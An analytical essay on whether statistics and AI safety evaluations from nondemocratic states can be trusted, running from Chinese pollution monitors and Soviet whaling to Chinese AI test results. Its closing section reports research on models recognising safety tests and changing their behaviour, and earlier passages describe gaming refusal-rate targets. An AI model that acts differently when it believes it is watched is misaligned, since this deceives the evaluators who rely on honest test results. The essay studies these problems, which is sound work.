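Automation succeeded because officials, though no more honest than before, could no longer edit the readings. Bad readings were therefore more likely to reach the leadership intact.

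China's central government had good reasons to want accurate pollution readings. It had been judging city leaders partly on environmental goals since 2005, so false readings could lead it to promote officials who lied. It also couldn't tell where its campaign against pollution was failing. Lying to the public no longer worked either, because people in Beijing could see the smog and the American embassy there had been publishing its own readings since 2008. A study of five large cities, described in Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China*, found significant differences between the local stations' data and those of American embassies and consulates.

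Growth figures are different because a high national total also makes the leadership look good. This may be why Beijing took pollution monitoring away from local governments but let its corrections to GDP fall behind. It has also tried to improve economic reporting, though. Since 2012 large firms have entered their data directly into a national database, but local governments have still found ways to skew it.

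### How cities got round the monitors

Officials soon found ways to fool the automated stations. In October 2016, police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the detectors' pipes, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Other cities sprayed water near the sensors. That December, China's top court and prosecutors made tampering with monitoring equipment a crime.

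The environment ministry had meanwhile taken the stations away from the cities. It hired six private firms to run them from 2016, paid the firms itself, and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces to keep the firms from getting too close to any local government. But the ministry did not stop a city from hiring the same firm for other work.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that the chance of a city giving a contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from 12.5 per cent. Once a city had signed such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, while satellite readings did not change significantly. Local inspectors also became less likely to penalise polluters near the stations, compared with those further away.

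Promotion again seems to have been the motive. The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress, and so could still hope to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues found no such effect where the secretary was 58 or older.

A fall of 3 to 5 per cent is small compared with the earlier rise of 35 per cent, so most of the correction seems to have lasted. The effect on real air quality may have been worse. A rough calculation by Fisman and colleagues suggests that, in cities that started out more polluted, these contracts cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the average improvement from real-time monitoring. This calculation is less reliable than the main result, because cities chose whether to sign a contract, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

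Generalising from air pollution is also risky. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) notes that there is little causal evidence on how to reduce this kind of cheating. A particle monitor measures one thing continuously and can be roughly checked against satellite data, but there is no such check for a safety test on an unreleased AI model.

### If AI safety scores became targets

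To meet TC260's 2024 standard in China, a chatbot developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of them. With exactly 500 questions, the model must refuse 475. A company whose model refused only 470 could pass by improving the model, or by replacing five questions it answered with five it would refuse.

A low score now mainly hurts the company. If Beijing started promoting provincial leaders partly for the share of local models that passed, the officials who are supposed to catch doctored tests would benefit from overlooking them. Many scores might then cluster just above 95 per cent, like the pollution readings just below 100.

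Such a cluster would be harder to interpret than the one in the pollution data, because a developer that honestly keeps training its model until it passes will also finish just above the line. Even without any falsification, the model might have learned to refuse little beyond the test questions. Publishing full scores would let outsiders look for a cluster, but they would need new questions to test whether the models were safer.

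Wallace's argument also suggests that dangers without a score would get less attention. CAICT found that AI agents often fail to refuse harmful tasks, a weakness that already fits this pattern. A target for refusing such tasks might fix this weakness but leave deception or loss of control neglected.

An international agreement could create the same problem if good scores won a country access to chips or protected it from sanctions, because its leaders would have a new reason to want good scores, whether or not they were true. Foreign governments may therefore learn more from figures that nobody is rewarded for, such as how many tests a laboratory ran and how long each one took. This advantage might not last, since officials would start to manipulate these figures too once they saw that foreign governments relied on them.

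### Greece

Democracies have also falsified important statistics. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greek debt and Argentine inflation as prominent examples from relatively democratic countries. Greece, too, had an important limit to stay under, because European Union rules cap yearly government deficits at 3 per cent of GDP. In 2004 Greece had to revise its 2003 deficit from 1.7 per cent of GDP to 4.6 per cent.

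Five years later Greece misreported its deficit again, on a larger scale. In spring 2009 the Greek government told its European partners to expect a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP. The government lost an election that October, and within weeks its successor raised the estimate to more than 12 per cent. The European Commission then found that Greek authorities had deliberately misreported figures and that politicians had interfered with the statistics.

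Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund economist, took over the Greek statistics agency in 2010 and put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent. The EU's statistical office accepted his figures. Greek prosecutors still charged him with inflating the deficit, and his critics said his figure had helped foreign creditors impose harsher spending cuts. He was never convicted of that charge, but in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for publishing the figures without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

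Officials can therefore be punished for honest statistics in democracies too. Some dictators have punished them far more severely. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. Still, Georgiou's trials gave other Greek statisticians good reason to keep quiet about unfavorable figures. American statisticians may have drawn a similar lesson in August 2025, when President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

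Greece's main advantage over a one-party state was its change of government. The new ministers could blame the deficit on their opponents, so they gained from revealing it quickly. A Chinese leader who exposed false national figures would usually be exposing his own party, and perhaps himself. But Greece had been sending its partners false figures for years before the election.

After Greece revised its deficit figures in 2004, the European Commission asked for the power to audit national accounts. The member governments, all of them democracies, refused, and so missed a chance to check Greece's figures. They agreed to stronger powers only in 2010, when Greece could no longer pay its debts without their help.

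## Did nondemocratic states tell the truth under earlier treaties?

Many treaties have relied on declarations, which are governments' formal statements about their own activities, such as how many whales their ships killed or how many missiles they own. The other members had to decide whether to believe these statements without any power to audit them, just as Greece's partners accepted its deficit figures for years. Some declarations by the Soviet Union, Russia and China were badly wrong, while others were accurate, even about nuclear weapons.

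### Soviet whaling

In 1946 fifteen countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed to limit whaling and to report the species, sex, length and location of every whale they caught. The Soviet Union began sending in false figures in 1948 and continued for about thirty years. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, or one in three. For some protected species, the reports omitted almost all of the catch. In the Antarctic, the Soviet Union reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721, and reported 4 southern right whales but killed 3,368.

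Soviet officials knew what their whaling fleets were really catching. *A Whale of a Deception*, by Clapham and Ivashchenko, reports that the fleets kept a second, secret log of their real catches. On his first voyage in 1964, a young biologist named Yuri Mikhalev noticed that the official log listed a Bryde's whale as a sei whale. His senior colleague said that the KGB officer on board had ordered it. Bryde's whales live only in warm water, so a correct entry would have shown that the fleet was hunting outside the Antarctic.

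Mikhalev and some colleagues complained, and the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, eventually summoned them to Moscow. He offered to stop the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev said there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov replied that grandchildren couldn't remove him from his job.

Soviet whaling crews earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary for meeting the plan's targets, which often rose after a good year. In 1966, inspectors on one fleet reported that it had missed its target even though 73 per cent of its catch broke the rules. The industry seems to have kept fairly accurate records for itself and given false ones to foreigners, whereas China's provinces inflated the growth figures they sent to their own government in Beijing.

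The false figures also led the other countries to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported most of them as males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it cut the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage whalers to hunt the smaller females, which were already badly depleted.

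Other countries had reasons for suspicion. The Soviet delegation supported lower catch limits in the 1950s, and some Norwegians suspected that it did so because only its competitors would obey them. In 1965 an Australian biologist, Graeme Chittleborough, calculated that humpbacks were dying much faster than reported catches could explain. He also pointed to two numbered metal tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks. The Soviet Union had returned both, saying that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale.

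Nobody on the Commission followed this up. It had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and the Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would walk out if they accused it openly. Norway had proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed the plan until 1972. Soviet officials had been told in 1961 that 60 per cent of the whales their fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and according to a secret Soviet report from that year, observers would end those catches.

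When observers finally came, the Soviet Union and Japan put them on each other's fleets, while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet. Others were easy to avoid because, as *What's the catch?* points out, a single inspector can't be on deck 24 hours a day. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that crews needed to distract the observer for only about half an hour while they cut up a whale, and that they illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year. Still, large-scale cheating stopped at about this time. Even poor inspection probably helped, though whales had also become scarce.

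The full story came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the fraud at a conference in Texas. Mikhalev and other former fleet biologists then recovered the true records, which researchers have used to correct most of the Soviet catch history.

The same records also helped to expose false reporting by Japan, a democracy. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016), in *Stretching the truth*, compared the lengths of female sperm whales that Soviet and Japanese fleets caught in the Southern Hemisphere before 1972. In the true data from one Soviet fleet, only 2.8 per cent of the females reached the legal minimum length, while Japan reported that 98.5 per cent of its own did. Japan's known cheating was on a smaller scale than the Soviet Union's, but its elections and free press did not expose it quickly. A Japanese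 scientist and a former whaling station manager began publishing evidence of false catch data only in 1999.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many of them at institutes under Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian drug developer.

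In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers at a military plant there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and spores blew over the neighbourhood for several hours. The government counted 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

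The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980. But the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax outbreak was believable, because anthrax occurs in livestock, and it convinced some able people. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible after questioning Soviet doctors. Those doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988.

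Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had meanwhile hidden notes and tissue samples from their autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson then took a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on 2 April 1979. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) later reconstructed the bacterium's genome from the autopsy specimens in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*.

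Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, revealed the wider programme when he defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, but he denied it. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to let British and American experts visit its laboratories, in return for Russian visits to theirs. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military sites. The US government believes that Russia still has an offensive programme.

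Senior Soviet leaders and officers knew about the programme, but many of the diplomats and doctors who defended the Soviet record apparently did not. Foreigners who judged that record by the sincerity of the people they met could therefore be badly mistaken. A government could make the same mistake if it asked a Chinese AI scientist about a model that only a company or the military had tested.

### CFC-11

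CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on such gases, required China to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, a group led by American government scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. Somebody seemed to have been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year since 2013.

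Monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan often receive air from eastern China. Scientists there record when the concentration of a gas jumps, then use weather models to work out where the air has been and how much of it the air must have picked up on the way. They traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The stations could not identify individual factories. But the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, went undercover and gathered evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) concluded that Chinese makers of insulating foam were using the gas widely. The group thought the makers had gone back to it because the legal substitute had become more expensive.

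China's first response was hostile. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) describes a July 2018 treaty meeting where the Chinese delegation praised the scientists but called EIA's accusations baseless. Four months later, China said at the next meeting that its monitoring of such chemicals was "extremely weak".

By then officials had started to find illegal factories. China's own account, the UNEP document *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes one behind a seafood workshop and two in disused industrial buildings. Officials inspected 1,172 companies in autumn 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly $200,000. Ten producers of a related chemical set up a fund that paid informants up to 500,000 yuan. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, some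 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–17 and back to the level before the surge.

Chinese regulators had known about some of the illegal production. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that regulators found 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018 and seized 84 tonnes. This was tiny compared with the extra emissions, so they may have had no idea of the scale. The three factories raided later held only 43 tonnes of finished gas between them. China never publicly identified most of the producers, who must have stopped out of fear of being caught next or for other reasons. Related emissions suggest that production began to fall in 2017 or 2018, so part of the decline may have started before the scandal.

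On this evidence, the CFC-11 case looks more like internal distortion than a lie by China's leaders. Small companies hid what they were doing, and once foreigners supplied the missing information, the leaders had good reason to act on it.

Emissions of a second gas, HFC-23, are harder to explain that way. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a waste product from making a common refrigerant. China reported that from 2018 its refrigerant plants destroyed 99.8 per cent of it. But Adam, Western and colleagues estimated from air measurements that eastern China released about 5,100 tonnes a year in 2021–23, almost as much as in 2015 (*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, 2024). For 2021, China declared 1,100 tonnes for the whole country, about 3,500 less than the measurements implied for the east alone.

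Some of the gap may come from unidentified sources, and emissions did fall by about 30 per cent between 2018 and 2023. But the correction has been far slower than it was for CFC-11. One possible reason is that HFC-23 comes mainly from established chemical plants whose good performance the government has already reported abroad, so exposing a problem there would be much more embarrassing than prosecuting the owner of a shed behind a seafood workshop.

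### Missiles that inspectors could count

Soviet declarations about missiles were much more reliable. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors visited more than a hundred Soviet sites to check the Soviet list. They also watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles, and a permanent team checked what left a missile factory in Votkinsk. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

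Some American intelligence analysts suspected that the Soviet Union owned hundreds more missiles than it declared, but no such stock ever turned up. There was one serious omission. In 1990, after their communist governments had fallen, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were found to have dozens of Soviet missiles of a type that the treaty banned. Moscow said it didn't have to declare them because it had handed them over before signing and no longer owned them.

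START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to declare how many warheads its missiles carried. Inspectors could make up to ten visits a year to count the warheads on a missile of their choice. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. The two sides argued for years about details, such as how much a cover over the warheads could block the inspectors' view. But no large hidden force had been discovered by the time the treaty expired in 2009.

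The INF inspections began in the same year that Soviet doctors were telling Americans about contaminated meat. Gorbachev's government was giving largely accurate figures about its missiles while lying about its biological weapons. The inspections are one obvious explanation for the difference. Others are that American satellites could already see many missile bases and that Gorbachev badly wanted the INF Treaty. He was also opening up other military secrets, and in 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

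### Russia's breach of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after thirteen years. By the late 2000s, according to American intelligence, Russia was testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia first fired it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then fired it over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

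The US government raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014, but did not name the missile, the 9M729, until 2017. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Europe. NATO formally backed the US accusation in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

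If the charge is true, Russia's leaders must have known, because an army can't deploy a new missile without their approval. But the strongest evidence is still secret. The United States persuaded its allies in private briefings, and the public had to take those governments' word for it. The CFC-11 measurements, by contrast, were published, so anyone with the right training could examine them.

Russia developed the 9M729 after inspections ended, but inspectors might well have missed it anyway. They had permanently monitored only one Russian factory, and a different company made this missile. Russia had also become less interested in the treaty. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that it bound Russia while neighbouring countries were free to build such missiles.

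### The cases we don't know about

We know only about the frauds that somebody detected. Suppose one state makes 100 false declarations and outsiders discover 10 of them, while a more open state makes 30 and outsiders discover 18. The more honest state then looks worse. Outsiders can challenge China's HFC-23 figures partly because China is upwind of a monitoring station in South Korea. Adam and colleagues note that existing stations can't check Russia's figures, or those of India, which reported no emissions from its refrigerant plants in 2021 and 2022.

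The Soviet frauds are also unusually well documented because the Soviet Union collapsed. Its scientists could then talk, and Russia had less reason to protect the Soviet Union's reputation. The Chinese Communist Party is still in power, so a lack of comparable revelations about China is weak evidence that there is nothing to reveal.

Honest declarations are also subject to selection, because states choose which treaties to join. If ten of twenty governments intend to obey a strict treaty and only those ten sign it, compliance will be perfect even if the inspections change nobody's behaviour. The Soviet Union fits this pattern quite well, since it resisted whaling observers while it was cheating and accepted missile inspectors once it had decided to give up the missiles. Researchers who compare regime types across hundreds of treaties face the same problem.

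A refusal can therefore be evidence of cheating, but it isn't proof. A government may also refuse inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets, and the owner of a frontier AI model would have both.

### How much of this carries over to AI

The missile treaties show that a nondemocratic government can give rivals accurate information about some of its most important weapons, but not that it would do so without checks or on a subject where it still hoped to gain an advantage. In the whaling case, Soviet delegates called for lower catch limits while their fleets ignored the existing ones, so a government's public position can be a poor guide to what it does. China's statements that AI must stay under human control are likewise poor evidence of what its laboratories do.

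AI models are much harder to check than missiles or gases. A missile needs a factory, a launcher and usually a test flight, while staff can copy a model in hours and store it anywhere. Missile counts change little from one month to the next, but a company can retrain a model the day after inspectors leave. A failed safety test also releases nothing that other countries could detect from across the border. Data centres are large enough to see, but inspectors can't tell from the building whether the model inside will help someone make a pathogen.

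Open-weight models are a partial exception because outsiders can test them, much as anyone downwind can sample the air. But China could still stop further CFC-11 emissions after they were exposed, whereas nobody can recall model weights once they are published.

Exposure has also been slow:

| False or disputed declaration | Began | First public accusation | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|
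| Soviet whaling | 1948 | 1965, without naming the country | 1993 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1970s | 1980 | 1992 |
| Chinese CFC-11 | About 2013 | 2018 | 2018, of weak monitoring |
| Russian INF missile | Late 2000s | 2014 | None |

Even the fastest of these discoveries took about five years, which would be far too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Historians could correct the record in the Soviet cases because someone had kept the secret catch logs and the autopsy samples. AI developers can automatically log every question and answer in a safety test, and an agreement could require them to keep those logs unaltered for many years. The logs would help later investigators and might make some officials more careful. They would do less to deter an official like Ishkov, who worried more about missing that year's plan than about what anyone might read thirty years later.

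## How far can AI safety evaluations from nondemocratic states be trusted?

Complete logs of a safety test would show what the testers asked and how the model answered, but not whether the testers asked about the right dangers or tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer. An evaluation can therefore mislead people even if all its numbers are correct. So far, the main problem with Chinese evaluations has been how much the companies and institutes leave out. American testers have rerun a few of the tests that Chinese companies reported for their own models, and got matching scores.

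Nearly all the evidence is about China, because institutions in the Gulf and Russia have published far fewer test results for outsiders to compare with results of their own.

### Which dangers the tests cover

In July 2025 CAICT, the testing body under China's industry ministry, released safety ratings for 15 open-source coding models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, reports that two of the models came from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

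According to Concordia AI, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. Some of China's best-known AI companies made these models, so CAICT is evidently able to publish bad news about them.

In 2025, however, the only other test results CAICT published were on how often models invent answers. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all 15 models in that test invented answers more than 10 per cent of the time. CAICT's original benchmark, from 2024, had also tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Its 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had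 stressed those risks in public.

CAICT itself gave part of the explanation. It wrote that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

A good score on a Chinese safety evaluation may partly reflect how closely a model follows the Communist Party's narratives. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that Chinese technical standards increasingly treat departures from the party's narratives as a security problem.

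American and Chinese testers score a model's political answers in opposite ways. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, and found that it agreed with about 26 per cent of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7 per cent in English. CAISI counted this as censorship, whereas a Chinese regulator might think 26 per cent was too low. Anyone who receives a single overall "safety" score from either government would need to know how much of it depends on the model's political answers.

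The frontier risks that CAICT added to its benchmark in 2026 close much of the gap on paper. CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. But a company that expects its model to fail can choose not to register it. Suppose three of ten companies have a dangerous model and two of those three don't register. Even if CAICT tested every registered model perfectly, it would find one dangerous model among eight, or 12.5 per cent, when the true share is 30 per cent.

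Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests for most of the dangers that worry foreign governments. Its July 2025 tests covered the risks mentioned earlier, as well as manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should stop. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. However, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

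That last result is less reassuring than a pass but easier to believe, because the laboratory admitted what its tests couldn't settle. In a later edition, the laboratory also tested AI agents and found that safety instructions in an agent's prompt gave only superficial protection when its behaviour began to drift.

### How hard the testers try

A finding that no model crossed a threshold means little unless readers know how hard the testers tried to make the models cross it. The British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, for example, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which according to NIST would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which a test with fewer attempts could have missed.

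Suppose Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten. A tester who made only three attempts would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing only failures, and could then have honestly reported that the model never finished.

Smaller choices, such as which prompt to use, can also affect the results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A developer usually knows best how to get good answers from its own model, and it has strong reason to share this knowledge for a mathematics test but much less for a test of whether the model can help with pathogens.

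CAISI also left the models' built-in refusals in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, so CAISI describes its misuse findings as a lower bound. A Chinese institute that tested the same way would also understate how much the model could help a criminal.

Chinese researchers have worked on making tests more realistic. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, a hacking test with several linked computers and real defences. Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that seven frontier models could exploit some simple flaws, but none got past defences such as web application firewalls. The team concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

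Conclusions like this go out of date quickly. By the following July, the British and American testers had judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the simulated network used to test Kimi K3 had no active defenders. But a government that received only the PACEbench conclusion, with no date or list of models, might still be relying on it.

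### What gets published

Many Chinese companies publish no safety results. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. A company counted if it reported even one result with one model.

Z.ai's practice has varied widely across its recent models. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding scores and compared the model favourably with American ones. CAISI found no results from the company on hacking, on whether outsiders could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, or on its safeguards against misuse.

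Two months later, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

As with the "dangerous" reports in the earlier example, an admission like this should make Z.ai's later reassurances somewhat more believable, but not much more, because warning that your model is alarmingly powerful is also good advertising. A company would get no such benefit from admitting that its model would help with a nerve agent. The two-week delay also could not make the weights safe, because users who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

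CAICT publishes more unfavourable results than most companies do, but usually doesn't name the models. It found, for example, that "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" produced 200 per cent more harmful content when testers tried to trick it. Readers can guess which model this was, but can't be sure.

Anonymity makes the results much less useful. If a foreign government knows only that two of fifteen models are high-risk, each model has a 13 per cent chance of being one of them. All fifteen were open-source, so the government could test them itself. But it couldn't check whether CAICT had rated the same models high-risk, so it would learn little about whether to trust CAICT's next evaluation.

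CAICT has a reasonable case for leaving out the names. It works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, and fewer might volunteer if a failure made headlines. Anonymity also gives a company less reason to hide a hazard, because admitting it does the company less harm. CAICT could keep this benefit by withholding the names from the public and giving them to foreign testers in confidence, though Chinese companies might not trust the US government with their secrets.

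Readers can also easily mistake results that are hard to find for results that have been suppressed. Ding reads Chinese and has followed CAICT's benchmark since it began, yet he concluded in 2025 that it had shrunk to little more than a test for invented answers. He corrected himself in 2026, after finding coding results he had missed.

### A Beijing organisation that names models

Concordia AI is more open than CAICT about whose models it describes. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 developers, both Chinese and foreign, and gives them risk scores for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first results. Over the previous year, the highest score had risen by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control.

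OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. The scores for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, rose sharply and then fell. GPT and Claude are among the most capable models in the world, so the scores must account for safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

Concordia, an organisation based in Beijing, was free to publish a comparison in which American models did well and Chinese models did not. This is evidence that Chinese evaluators can publish results that are unfavourable to Chinese companies. But Concordia is not a government body, and the government might respond quite differently if a state institute published the same comparison.

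The 2026 findings are more worrying. The archive of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists a May report that found safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia launched a new version of the platform three weeks before the August announcement, so some of the jump may come from the new version, just as new instruments may explain part of the jump in China's reported air pollution. But the new version can't easily explain the trend in the first results, or why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were much better at hacking than the models of a year earlier.

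### When outsiders test the same model

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about as capable as two-month-old American models according to DeepSeek's own figures, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The two sides disagreed because they chose different tests, not because either had invented results. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's reported tests, a set of difficult science questions, and reproduced the result. DeepSeek picked the tests in its own report, whereas CAISI settled on its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public.

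CAISI's two coding tests show how large the effect can be. SWE-Bench Verified uses public problems from real software projects. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires the model to rewrite a program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |

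The Chinese models were six or seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but more than thirty points behind on the private one, PortBench. This is most likely because they had trained on the public problems or many similar ones. But PortBench may also suit American models for some reason unrelated to general ability, and Chinese researchers can't check because CAISI keeps the test private.

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it clearly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, but agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. UK AISI (2026), the British government's institute, found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at narrow hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's finding on hacking.

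Britain is a close American ally, so agreement from another country would be more convincing. Neo Research, an independent laboratory in Singapore, reached a result more favorable to DeepSeek. It estimated that V4 Pro's hacking ability was three to six months behind that of Anthropic's Mythos, which fits what DeepSeek had claimed. CAISI's figure of eight months is an average over five fields, so the two estimates may not conflict.

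Where CAISI disagreed with a company, the company had made its model look more capable than CAISI found it to be. The parties to an AI agreement would mainly fear the opposite, that a state was hiding a dangerous ability. CAISI's tests show that Chinese companies choose flattering results when they want customers, but the tests can't show whether those companies would hide alarming results if the government restricted dangerous models.

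Safeguard evaluations from inside and outside China roughly agree, although no published pair covers the same model. CAICT found in 2025 that coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu often wrote attack code when asked. In 2026 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working attack, and it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent such work either. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The American models' higher refusal rate is consistent with Concordia's low risk scores for GPT and Claude.

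The GLM-5.2 result also exposes a weakness in China's official tests. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but it helped with all ten attacks when CAISI presented them as technical work. TC260's refusal test for chatbots is much closer to the first test, so a model like GLM-5.2 could score well on it and still help an attacker who presents an attack as technical work.

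### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model works out that it is being tested. Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test to place several models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. It measured how often they showed "evaluation awareness", which The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes as recognising the test and adjusting answers.

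The rate was 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 39 per cent for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 60 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate of any model tested, at nearly 80 per cent. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the rate for Chinese models had risen from almost zero within a few months.

Suppose four models would each misbehave in 30 per cent of real situations, but never when they recognise a test. If their recognition rates were the ones that Neo Research found, testers would see these results:

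| Recognition rate | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
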